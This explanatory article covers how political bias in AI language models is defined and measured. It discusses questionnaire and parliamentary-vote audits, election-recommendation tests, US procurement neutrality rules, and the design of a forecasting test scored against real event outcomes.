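# Measuring political bias in AI systems with forecasts of real events

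## Political bias and probability forecasts: the basic ideas

Political bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic tendency to favour one political side over another. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. Researchers usually look for bias by asking a model for its opinions, or by comparing how it handles requests from the two sides. They can also ask it for the probability of future events, such as a party winning a seat or a bill passing, and check after the events whether its errors tend to favour one side.

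### Three meanings of political bias

A *value lean* is a model's tendency to favour one side's goals or policies when it gives opinions or advice. For example, a model has a value lean if it recommends a higher minimum wage nearly every time users ask for its view. Facts alone can't settle whether the model should recommend this. Two people can agree on every estimate of how raising the minimum wage would affect jobs and pay and still disagree about whether to raise it, because they weigh the gains and losses differently.

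*Unequal treatment* means that a model handles similar requests differently depending on which political side they favor. For example, a model might write a poem praising a Democratic senator but refuse to write one praising a Republican senator. An auditor can count such refusals over hundreds of pairs of requests, and the count is objective enough. It is harder to decide whether the two requests in a pair were really alike, because senators have different records and a critic can always argue that the different answers reflect differences between the senators.

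A model can also have *skewed beliefs about facts*, meaning that the figures or probabilities it gives depart from the truth in a direction that suits one side. If a model gives Democratic candidates a 60% chance on average across a large set of close races, and they win half of them, its forecasts were too favorable to Democrats, and a conservative and a progressive can both see this from the results. Only this kind of bias can be checked against correct answers. When it appears in predictions, we call it *directional forecast bias*, a systematic tendency to give too much probability to outcomes that help one political side.

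Answers to questions about the past, such as last year's crime rate, can also be checked against known facts. But the answer is often in a model's training text, so a correct reply may show only that the model memorised it. Forecasts avoid this problem because the result of a future election, for example, cannot be in the training text.

A model can lean politically in its values, its forecasts, or both. A model with strongly left-leaning values could forecast elections without favoring either side, while one that declines to give political opinions could still overestimate the right's chances every time. Unbiased forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model's opinions are neutral, and one-sided opinions are weak evidence that its forecasts are poor.

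### Neutrality rules for US government purchases

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows US agency heads to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements into their outputs, unless the user prompts for those judgements or can readily see them.

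Truth-seeking concerns beliefs about facts. Ideological neutrality combines value lean and unequal treatment. It also depends on the developer's intentions, which no test of a model's answers can establish.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to write both principles into new contracts for language models. It gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should also make the relevant terms material to payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum sets no test or pass mark. An agency that wants more than basic documentation can ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought's example is a set of prompt pairs on political topics, which checks for unequal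 treatment. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Agencies are still writing it into contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described the clause that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, adopted after two rounds of public comment. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, as is the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first when users ask for facts or analysis. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and unsolicited ideological content, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI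 Contract Clause*. A few days later, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that a senior procurement official had sent the military's buyers a memo supporting the same two principles.

A vendor can therefore lose business over a property that neither the order nor the memorandum defines numerically. The buyer and vendor may well have different politics, and each has reason to distrust a test that depends on the other's judgement of what is neutral. Both can check the results of real events, which neither of them chose, but those results bear only on the factual part of the dispute.

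### Forecasts and how to score them

A *probability forecast* assigns a number between 0 and 100% to a stated event, as in "There is a 70% chance that the Democrats win a majority of House seats." Theclaim "The Democrats should do well in November" is not a probability forecast, since it gives no number and is compatible with almost any result.

To score a forecast, someone has to specify in advance what counts as the event, the deadline, and which source will be used to decide the outcome. Once the answer has been settled under those rules, the item is a *resolved question*. Much political argument is about claims that never reach this stage. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns whether the forecast was good. If they win and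 the market falls, the same bad economy may have caused both. Partisans disagree most about claims of this kind, which are also the claims that resolved questions cover worst.

A *prediction market* is a market in contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar if the Republican wins trades at 62 cents, the price implies a probability of about 62%. Forecasts can be compared with market prices, which show how likely other informed people thought the same event was at the same time. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities directly from their users, without trading.

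The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and results. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, a perfect score is 0, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to everything. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten events, seven of which happen, gets an average of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

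That forecaster is also well *calibrated*, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is useful, but it is a low bar on its own. If 30% of the events in a set of questions happen (the *base rate*), someone who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to make that distinction, which is why tournaments tend to use it or a related score instead of calibration alone.

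### Why an accuracy score hides direction

The Brier score is awkward for studying political bias because it doesn't show which side a forecaster overrates. Suppose the left has a true 60% chance of winning each of 100 races, and wins exactly 60. One forecaster correctly gives the left a 60% chance in every race, another gives it 70%, and a third gives it 50%. The second overrates the left and the third overrates the right, but both get a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the first.

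| Forecaster | Chance given to the left | Squared error when the left wins (60 races) | Squared error when the right wins (40 races) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Overrates the left | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Overrates the right | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two biased forecasters get the same expected score because their errors are the same size. If an event has a true chance *p* and the forecast is off by an amount *d*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + *d*². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for error, and because *d* is squared, an error of plus 10 points adds exactly as much as an error of minus 10. A bias that makes a 60% favourite look like a coin toss raises the expected score only from 0.24 to 0.25.

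A calibration chart can also miss the direction of a bias. Suppose every race is a true toss-up and a forecaster always gives the left a 60% chance. Half the questions ask whether the left will win, and half ask whether the right will. On the chart, events given 60% and events given 40% both happen half the time, which looks like ordinary overconfidence. A forecaster who always gave the right 60% would produce the same chart, because it groups answers by probability and doesn't show which party each question was about. To find the direction, evaluators need to record which side each outcome would help and keep the plus or minus sign on every error, as the signed error does.

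### How well AI systems forecast

Language models have quickly become better at forecasting. Until recently, they were so poor at it that their mistakes were weak evidence of political bias. Metaculus runs tournaments called FutureEval in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, answer the same questions as professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

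Metaculus calculates the gap in points by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what actually happened and multiplying it by 100. If the professionals gave 60% to the event that occurred, a gap of 0.26 points means that the bots gave it about 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, which on the same question would put the bots at about 49%. By spring 2026 it had shrunk to 1.25. A result this close to zero does not prove that the teams are equal, and Wilson notes that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Most bots are also much weaker than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

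Other comparisons give broadly similar results. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its organisers announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from that group. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms. However, the organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecasting writer de Neufville (2026) reported thinking, by August 2026, that the best models were close to the best people on social and political questions. A year earlier de Neufville, who has since worked with the AI forecasting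 company Preseen, had written that the models could not compete on such questions.

Most of the leading systems are specialised systems that search the news and often combine several models' answers. Alexander puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. An audit of political bias will often be about an ordinary chatbot, and findings about specialised systems may not apply to it.

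### What forecasting skill adds to a test of bias

Skill matters because the same political lean makes up a larger share of a forecaster's avoidable error when the forecaster is more skilled. A forecaster might overrate the left's chances by 3 percentage points on average and also misjudge each race by around 20 points in no consistent direction. This scatter adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the Brier score and the lean adds 0.03² = 0.0009, so the lean is about 2% of the avoidable error. If the scatter falls to 5 points, it adds only 0.0025, and the same lean is about a quarter of the avoidable error.

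The results still contain a lot of luck. Even the accurate forecaster in the table scored 0.24. Comparing a model's forecast with a market price for the same event removes most of this luck, because the outcome is the same for both. In that comparison, less scatter makes a small lean much easier to see, provided the price is close to the true probability.

Weak forecasters also make errors that look political but have nothing to do with politics. If the right is an 80% favourite in most of a set of races, and an underconfident model gives every favourite 65%, the model underrates the right by 15 points in those races. The same model will seem biased against the left in a set of races where the left is usually ahead.

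Good overall accuracy limits how large a lean can be across the whole set of questions, but it is much weaker evidence about any one topic. FutureEval's questions cover business, technology and sport as well as politics, so a tilt confined to the political ones would barely affect the total. Something similar may have happened with forecasts about AI. Alexander observes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Some experts doubt that these forecasts have any special problem, and a single miss at 5% proves little. But repeated misses in the same direction are harder to put down to luck, and they were not apparent from the forecasters'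 excellent average scores.

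## What opinion questionnaires and other audits find

Most audits of political bias in language models test whether the models' values lean left or right, usually with a questionnaire designed for people. The scores nearly always put the models left of centre. Critics doubt that the scores mean much, because small changes in the wording of the questions can shift them. Other researchers have tried tasks closer to what models do for users, such as drafting an opinion piece or advising a voter, and found more mixed results.

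### How the Political Compass Test works

The Political Compass Test is a free online quiz launched in 2001. It has 62 statements on subjects ranging from multinational companies to astrology. Respondents must answer each one with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10. The economic score runs from left to right and the social score from libertarian to authoritarian, so someone with two negative scores is placed in the "libertarian left" quarter of the chart.

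To test a model, researchers usually send it one statement at a time with the four options and an instruction to pick one, then enter its answers on the website. A model's answers may vary, so researchers often repeat the test and average the scores. If they can inspect the model's internal calculations, they can read the probability it gives each option instead of using its written answer.

The website's owners do not publish the scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and comparing them with the resulting scores. They fitted a formula to 322 of the sets, and it predicted the scores of the other 50 almost perfectly.

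In this reconstruction, 18 statements affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. One, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 points for a social statement. The larger economic weights make up for the smaller number of economic statements, since 18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20 points, the full width of the scale. The larger weights also make the economic score noisier. A model answering at random would typically score about 2 points from zero on the economic scale and about 1.2 points from zero on the social scale.

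### Where the models score

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the Political Compass Test and two similar quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. Nearly all the models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. Their economic scores on the Political Compass correlated closely with those on 8Values (0.92) and SapplyValues (0.91), where 1 is a perfect correlation.

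The questionnaires were much less consistent in what they measured as "libertarian". The Political Compass social score had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues measure of attitudes to authority, but a strong one (0.72) with its measure of cultural progressivism. A model with a "libertarian" Political Compass score therefore probably gives progressive answers to cultural questions, but its answers may not particularly oppose state power.

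Survey questions written by professional pollsters give a similar overall result. In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) put questions from the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center to 43 models from the US, Europe, China and the Middle East, and most came out centre-left or left. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the basic score as (*D* − *R*) / *N*, where *D* and *R* are the numbers of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican answers and *N* is the total, including neutral ones. A model with 50 pro-Democratic, 20 pro-Republican and 30 neutral answers would score 0.3. Peng and colleagues then adjust the score for how consistent the answers are.

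Studies disagree about whether larger models lean further left. Peng and colleagues found that size was not a strong predictor. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a voter's views with the parties' positions, and found the strongest lean towards left-wing parties in larger models. Larger models may score further left partly because the smallest ones can barely do the test. In Debevc and colleagues' analysis of individual economic answers, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models chose a left-leaning option 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss, while the largest did so 71% of the time. The small model scored near the centre because its answers had little to do with the statements, so its score does not show that it is centrist.

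### Whether the scores predict anything else

A questionnaire score would matter more if it predicted how a model behaves on practical tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues tested this by giving each of the 26 models the headline and opening paragraph of 1,063 news articles and asking it to place each article on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. They compared the resulting 27,638 labels with those of Ground News, a website that combines several organisations' ratings of news outlets.

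On average, the models' labels were about a quarter of a step to the left of Ground News's, and the models recognised far-left articles more reliably than far-right ones. The average error does not obviously fit the questionnaire results. The models tended to label neutral news as slightly left-wing, whereas a left-wing reader might be expected to see it as right-wing.

Sakhawat and colleagues found that a model's questionnaire position did not significantly predict its labelling errors. The result closest to significance (p = 0.066) suggested that models with more progressive scores had a smaller gap between their errors on far-right and far-left articles. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because with 26 models a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, and these models differed little in their politics. The Ground News labels also describe whole outlets,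 so a model that correctly labels an article in a partisan newspaper as neutral is scored as wrong.

Debevc and colleagues have more direct evidence because they changed the models' apparent politics. Telling one Gemma model to adopt a free-market role moved its economic score from −2.7 to +6.9, and a Marxist role moved it to −7.4. When they then used political roles in a hate-speech detection task, the choice of role typically shifted the probability that a model gave to "hate speech" by only 2 to 14 percentage points. A large change on the questionnaire therefore doesn't imply a similarly large change in other tasks.

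### Wording, forced choices and refusals

The best-known criticism of these tests comes from a 2024 paper by Röttger and colleagues. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' answers in that study flipped when the researchers forced them to pick one of the test's options, and changed again when the researchers slightly reworded the prompts or let the models answer freely.

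Kamal and colleagues followed this up with four small open models and found that the wording of the instruction significantly affected the economic score, while technical settings such as the randomness of the output mostly had little effect. They also trained the models further on eight sets of text, four political and four not. The non-political text significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, compared with 13 of 16 for the political text. They point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so they doubt that the test measures anything like a political view.

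That conclusion may be too strong. Further training can change how a model responds to political statements, even when the training text isn't about politics, so the test may be detecting a real change. But the finding makes it hard to assume that a score still applies after developers update the model.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better measure. They combined the Political Compass statements with 27 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and wrote a reworded and a politically reversed version of each. They introduced the statements in ten ways, such as "Please respond to the provided statement", and collected 88,110 answers from 11 models, mostly as free text. They did not count a model as biased if it agreed with both a left-wing statement and its right-wing opposite.

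No model scored clearly on the right, and models trained to follow instructions generally leaned left. But the measured bias depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored further left on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey. It also gave inconsistent answers, agreeing both that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support and that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. It may have tended to agree with any statement it was given.

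Wording mattered most for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. One version of Meta's Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing when Faulborn and colleagues asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond". Few users talk to base models, and GPT-4, which many people used, stayed near the centre.

Sakhawat and colleagues found much smaller wording effects. Across seven models and ten versions of the instruction, wording explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained more than 90%. This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to, because a one-point shift from wording hardly affects the ranking of models that are far apart. The same shift could still decide whether a model close to zero counts as left-wing or right-wing.

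Some changes in wording shift scores by well over a point. Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversational tests, this moved the social score between 0.6 and 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end. A model's habits with multiple-choice questions can matter even more. A model that always picked the first option would score zero on economics but 4.4 points from the centre on the social scale. Averaging the scores from the original and reversed option orders removes this error, but it can affect any study that uses only one order.

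Refusals are harder to deal with. The Political Compass Test has no "don't know" option, so a researcher has to leave out a model that won't answer, pressure it, or guess what it would have said. Kamal and colleagues threw out any test with a missing answer, and so lost 187 of a planned 2,880. Reading the probabilities directly avoids missing answers, but only because the calculation ignores everything except the four permitted options, so a model that would decline to answer in an ordinary conversation still gets a position on the chart.

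### Whether the leftward direction is real

Defenders of this research accept many of these criticisms but argue that different methods keep pointing the same way. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, concedes that people don't normally use chatbots by making them pick from a list. Rozado therefore combined three political quizzes with three measures based on longer texts:

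- whether a model's writing used more of the phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "balanced budget"
- whether software judged its policy recommendations to be left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- whether it wrote more warmly about left-wing or right-wing public figures, using a list of 290 names

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* covers 20 conversational models, six base models and two models that a developer had trained to be left-wing or right-wing. All the conversational models had combined scores left of centre. The base models leaned only mildly left on the three text measures and mostly scored near the centre on the quizzes, perhaps because their quiz answers were often incoherent.

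This is good evidence against the claim that the lean comes entirely from forced choices, since three of the four methods don't use them. But each method has its own problems. Rozado notes that the Democratic phrases may just be more common in everyday English, which would make almost any writer look like a Democrat. Even the deliberately right-wing model leaned only slightly Republican on that measure. The software that judged the texts could have a lean too. Rozado also says that a different set of methods might rank the models differently, so the direction of the lean is better supported than any ranking of the models.

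Ordinary readers see a similar lean. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reported on a study in which more than 10,000 people in the US rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the raters' own politics.

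In the newest test of this kind, the Washington Post put political questions to the models behind several popular chatbots and also got mostly left-leaning answers (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, although the right-wing social network Gab promotes it as a model built on conservative principles.

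### Parliamentary votes

Questionnaires contain only a few dozen hand-picked statements. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The researchers removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told each model to vote for or against the rest. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

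In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing, green and social-democratic parties and least with those of right-wing parties such as Vox in Spain and the PVV in the Netherlands. Rewording the instruction changed some individual votes, especially by smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on economic and cultural scales. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on these scales for the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. The researchers found a formula that predicted the ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. Most models came out centre-left on economics. On cultural issues, in the Dutch results they were near moderate or mildly traditional parties and far from the progressive ones. The formula worked well when the researchers tested it on parties they had left out, but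 it was based on no more than 15 parties in any country.

These audits use real political decisions, but the researchers told the models to vote on each motion, not to forecast whether it would pass. The parliament's decision therefore doesn't make any answer right or wrong. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that votes for nearly everything will agree most with whichever parties do the same, regardless of their politics.

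A second experiment avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues gave the models the same motions again but said that a particular party had proposed them. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 45 when they are attributed to Vox, its score for Vox is −15%. Most models became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so strongly in all three countries. But Mistral's model became less supportive for nearly all the Norwegian parties, and Llama 2 often became more supportive whichever party the researchers named.

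Because the text of the motion stays the same, nobody can argue that the right-wing proposals were worse. A defender could still say that the party's name contains useful information, for example about how the party would carry out a vaguely worded proposal. Most of the models were also small and old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

### Texts written before the Swedish election

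A larger and more recent study found a much smaller lean. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release, describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote before Sweden's election in autumn 2026. The researchers gave the models 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues such as whether to cut taxes or nationalise schools. One of the researchers was Röttger, who led the 2024 criticism of the Political Compass Test.

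The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared it with the Swedish parties' campaign positions. The models did not consistently favour any party and often ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, was the exception and differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. Models instructed to argue for or against something largely did so.

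These models may have looked more centrist than those in earlier studies for several reasons. They were newer, and a model writing an analysis can present both sides, which it can't do when it has to choose between "agree" and "disagree". The political centre also differs between Sweden and the US. A text in favour of publicly funded health care would be unremarkable in Sweden but would place its writer on the left in the US. Chalmers University of Technology also notes that the study left out users' earlier conversations, which can affect the answers they get.

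### Advice to voters in the 2026 US midterms

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the midterms, the participants used their own accounts to ask about the candidates, the government's record, local election news and how to vote. They asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of their past conversations on and twice with it off.

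Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory. Switching memory on moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which is a small effect. Overall, memory changed the ratings by only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, after allowing for ordinary variation between answers. Some individual changes were much larger. For example, one Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer with memory off and one rated −3 with it on.

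The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. These results suggest that an audit using a blank account will miss some of the bias that users see, and that two users can honestly disagree about which way ChatGPT leans.

Another test before the midterms got very different results by making the models choose. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), summarising a report by TechCrunch, says that Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in less than 10% of races.

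Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, gives the full counts from Convovo's published data. Each model answered three times for each of 479 races.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of these naming the model's usual party | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |
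| Share of all answers naming that party | 75% | 66% |

The pattern is still very one-sided when refusals are counted. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't just picking the local favourite.

OpenAI objected that the test did not show what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. The spokesperson pointed out that Convovo had used the developer interface, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that the consumer app had refused to answer the same question. The Princeton results support this objection, since real users almost never got a recommendation.

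The result is still relevant despite this objection, because other companies build products on the developer interface, and their customers may never see ChatGPT's safeguards. Sizov also reports that Parikh later used simple prompts to get the consumer apps to name candidates, and that their answers largely matched the earlier ones.

A bigger difficulty is that a forced choice can make a small preference look large. If a model rates Democrats only very slightly higher than their opponents, but always names the candidate it rates higher, it will name the Democrat nearly every time. The 97% therefore measures how consistently GPT prefers Democrats, but gives little idea of how strongly.

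It's also unclear how much of the preference comes from the models themselves. Both could search the web, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the models' slant to their choice of sources and topics. Convovo also ran a test with search turned off, but one version of it added the candidates' names and parties to the question. 林 reports that in that version Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because both changes were made at once, the test can't show which one caused the refusals.

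Grok's results are a reason not to treat a model's politics as fixed. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by one of the Stanford study's co-authors, says that Americans rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. About a year later, a newer Grok recommended Republicans. Either the model had changed or the two tests measure different things, and quite possibly both.

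### What counts as neutral

An auditor who says that a model leans left needs to specify the reference point it is left of. The audits use different reference points, chosen by different people.

| Audit | Reference point | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires given by Sakhawat and colleagues | The midpoint of each quiz's scales | The makers of the quizzes |
| News labels in the same study | Ground News's ratings of outlets | Media-monitoring organisations |
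| Peng and colleagues | As many pro-Democratic as pro-Republican answers | The researchers |
| Faulborn and colleagues | Equal agreement with left-wing and right-wing statements | Two of the researchers, who labelled the statements |
| Exler and colleagues | German parties' positions | The parties, through the Wahl-O-Mat |
| Stanford GSB | Readers' own sense of slant | More than 10,000 people in the US |
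| Chen and colleagues | Party votes and expert ratings of parties | The parties and political scientists |
| Chalmers University of Technology | Swedish parties' campaign positions | The parties |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Zero on the slant scale, and the same user's answers without memory | The researchers and two AI judges |
| Convovo's midterm test | The party of the candidate named | Convovo |

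The definition of neutrality can change whether a model is rated as biased. Suppose a survey covers ten issues, and most voters take the Democratic side on seven and the Republican side on three. A model that always agrees with the majority would score (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4 on the basic scale that Peng and colleagues use, which counts as leaning Democratic. A model that took each party's side on five issues would score zero, but it would disagree with most voters on at least two. Either model could reasonably be called neutral, and surveying models cannot settle which definition is better.

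The zero on the Political Compass has even less justification. Debevc and colleagues point out that there's no reason to think it matches the average public view in any country today. Telling a model to be centrist doesn't produce a score of zero either. When they gave the largest Gemma model that instruction, it chose the "strongly" options much less often, but 64% of its economic answers still leaned left, down from 71%.

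Using the parties as a reference point ties the result to real politics, but the standard moves whenever the parties do. If a country's main right-wing party shifted further right, an unchanged model would look more left-wing than before. Convovo's test has no obvious neutral result. An even split between the parties would mean recommending many candidates with no chance of winning, while following the local majority would mean telling people in safe seats to vote for the incumbent party. Refusing might be the most neutral answer, but Convovo designed its prompt to prevent refusals.

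Two of the experiments largely avoid this problem by changing only one thing. Chen and colleagues changed the party named on a motion, and the Princeton group switched ChatGPT's memory on and off. If the answer changes, the auditor can tell that the model responds to the party or the user without first deciding where the centre is, but still can't tell which of the two answers was fair.

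## How the forecasting test works

A forecasting test measures an AI system's forecasts against the results of real events, so nobody has to decide where the political centre is. Most of the choices that could skew the test come before the first result, so evaluators should make and publish them before then.

### Choosing the questions

Evaluators need a rule that selects questions without anyone judging individual cases. For example, the rule could be "every House, Senate and governor's race that the exchange Kalshi lists on September 1, if traders have spent at least $10,000 on it". Anyone who applies this rule will get the same list.

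The choice of questions matters because a model's errors can differ between topics. Suppose a model overrates the left's chances by 6 points on election questions and underrates them by 6 points on economic ones. A set of 80 election questions and 20 economic questions would give an average error of 3.6 points in favour of the left, while the opposite mix would give 3.6 points in favour of the right. Both averages are correct for their own questions, so evaluators should also report the error for each topic.

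Each question also needs a deadline and a source that will settle it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, set both for the questions in a 2019 forecasting contest. According to IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge 2*, an experienced team wrote the questions and named the data source for each one. The team accepted no outside suggestions, so contestants couldn't influence the choice of questions, but they had to trust the team. A mechanical rule for choosing questions, such as taking them from a betting exchange, requires less trust, but an exchange only lists questions that people want to bet on.

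### Deciding which side each outcome helps

Side coding is easy for elections. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied who bet on the 2024 US elections. They classified the "yes" side of each Kalshi contract as Republican or Democratic from the contract's definition alone, which left little room for judgement, and counted a purchase of "no" as a bet on the other party. This method covered 92.6% of the money traders spent buying election contracts.

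Other questions are harder to code. High inflation usually hurts the president's party, so the coding of an inflation question depends on which party holds the presidency. "Helping a side" can also mean different things. A record-hot summer is bad news for people who worry about climate change, but it supports their case for cutting emissions. A left-leaning forecaster might overestimate the chance of record heat because it fits their beliefs, or underestimate it because they dread it. The coding instructions therefore need a single definition for all questions, such as "which party would prefer to see this in the news a week before an election?"

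Two coders with opposing politics can work separately, and the evaluator can drop any question they disagree on. The coders should finish before the results are known, because hindsight affects these judgements. For example, once a government shutdown has ended, coders may be tempted to say that it helped whichever party then rose in the polls.

### Balancing the wording

Some models may give too high a probability to whatever event the question names, much as GPT-3.5 seemed to agree with whatever statement it was given. If a model adds 5 percentage points to the probability of every named event, and every question asks whether the Democrat will win, the model will appear to favour the left by 5 points. The evaluator can prevent this by asking about the Republican instead in a random half of the races. The error then raises the left's chances by 5 points in one half and lowers them by 5 points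 in the other, so it cancels out on average.

Before scoring, the evaluator converts all the answers to the same direction. In a two-candidate race, a 45% chance for the Republican becomes a 55% chance for the Democrat. This doesn't work if an independent could win, because a Republican defeat no longer means a Democratic victory. In that case, the coders have to decide in advance which outcome counts as helping the left.

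### Recording the forecasts

The evaluator should record the exact version of the model, the prompt, the time, and whether the model could search the web. Search can greatly affect accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives results for 64 prediction market questions that closed in August 2025. The system's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without search, which is worse than answering 50% every time. If a model can't read the news, errors that favour one side may only reflect news it has missed.

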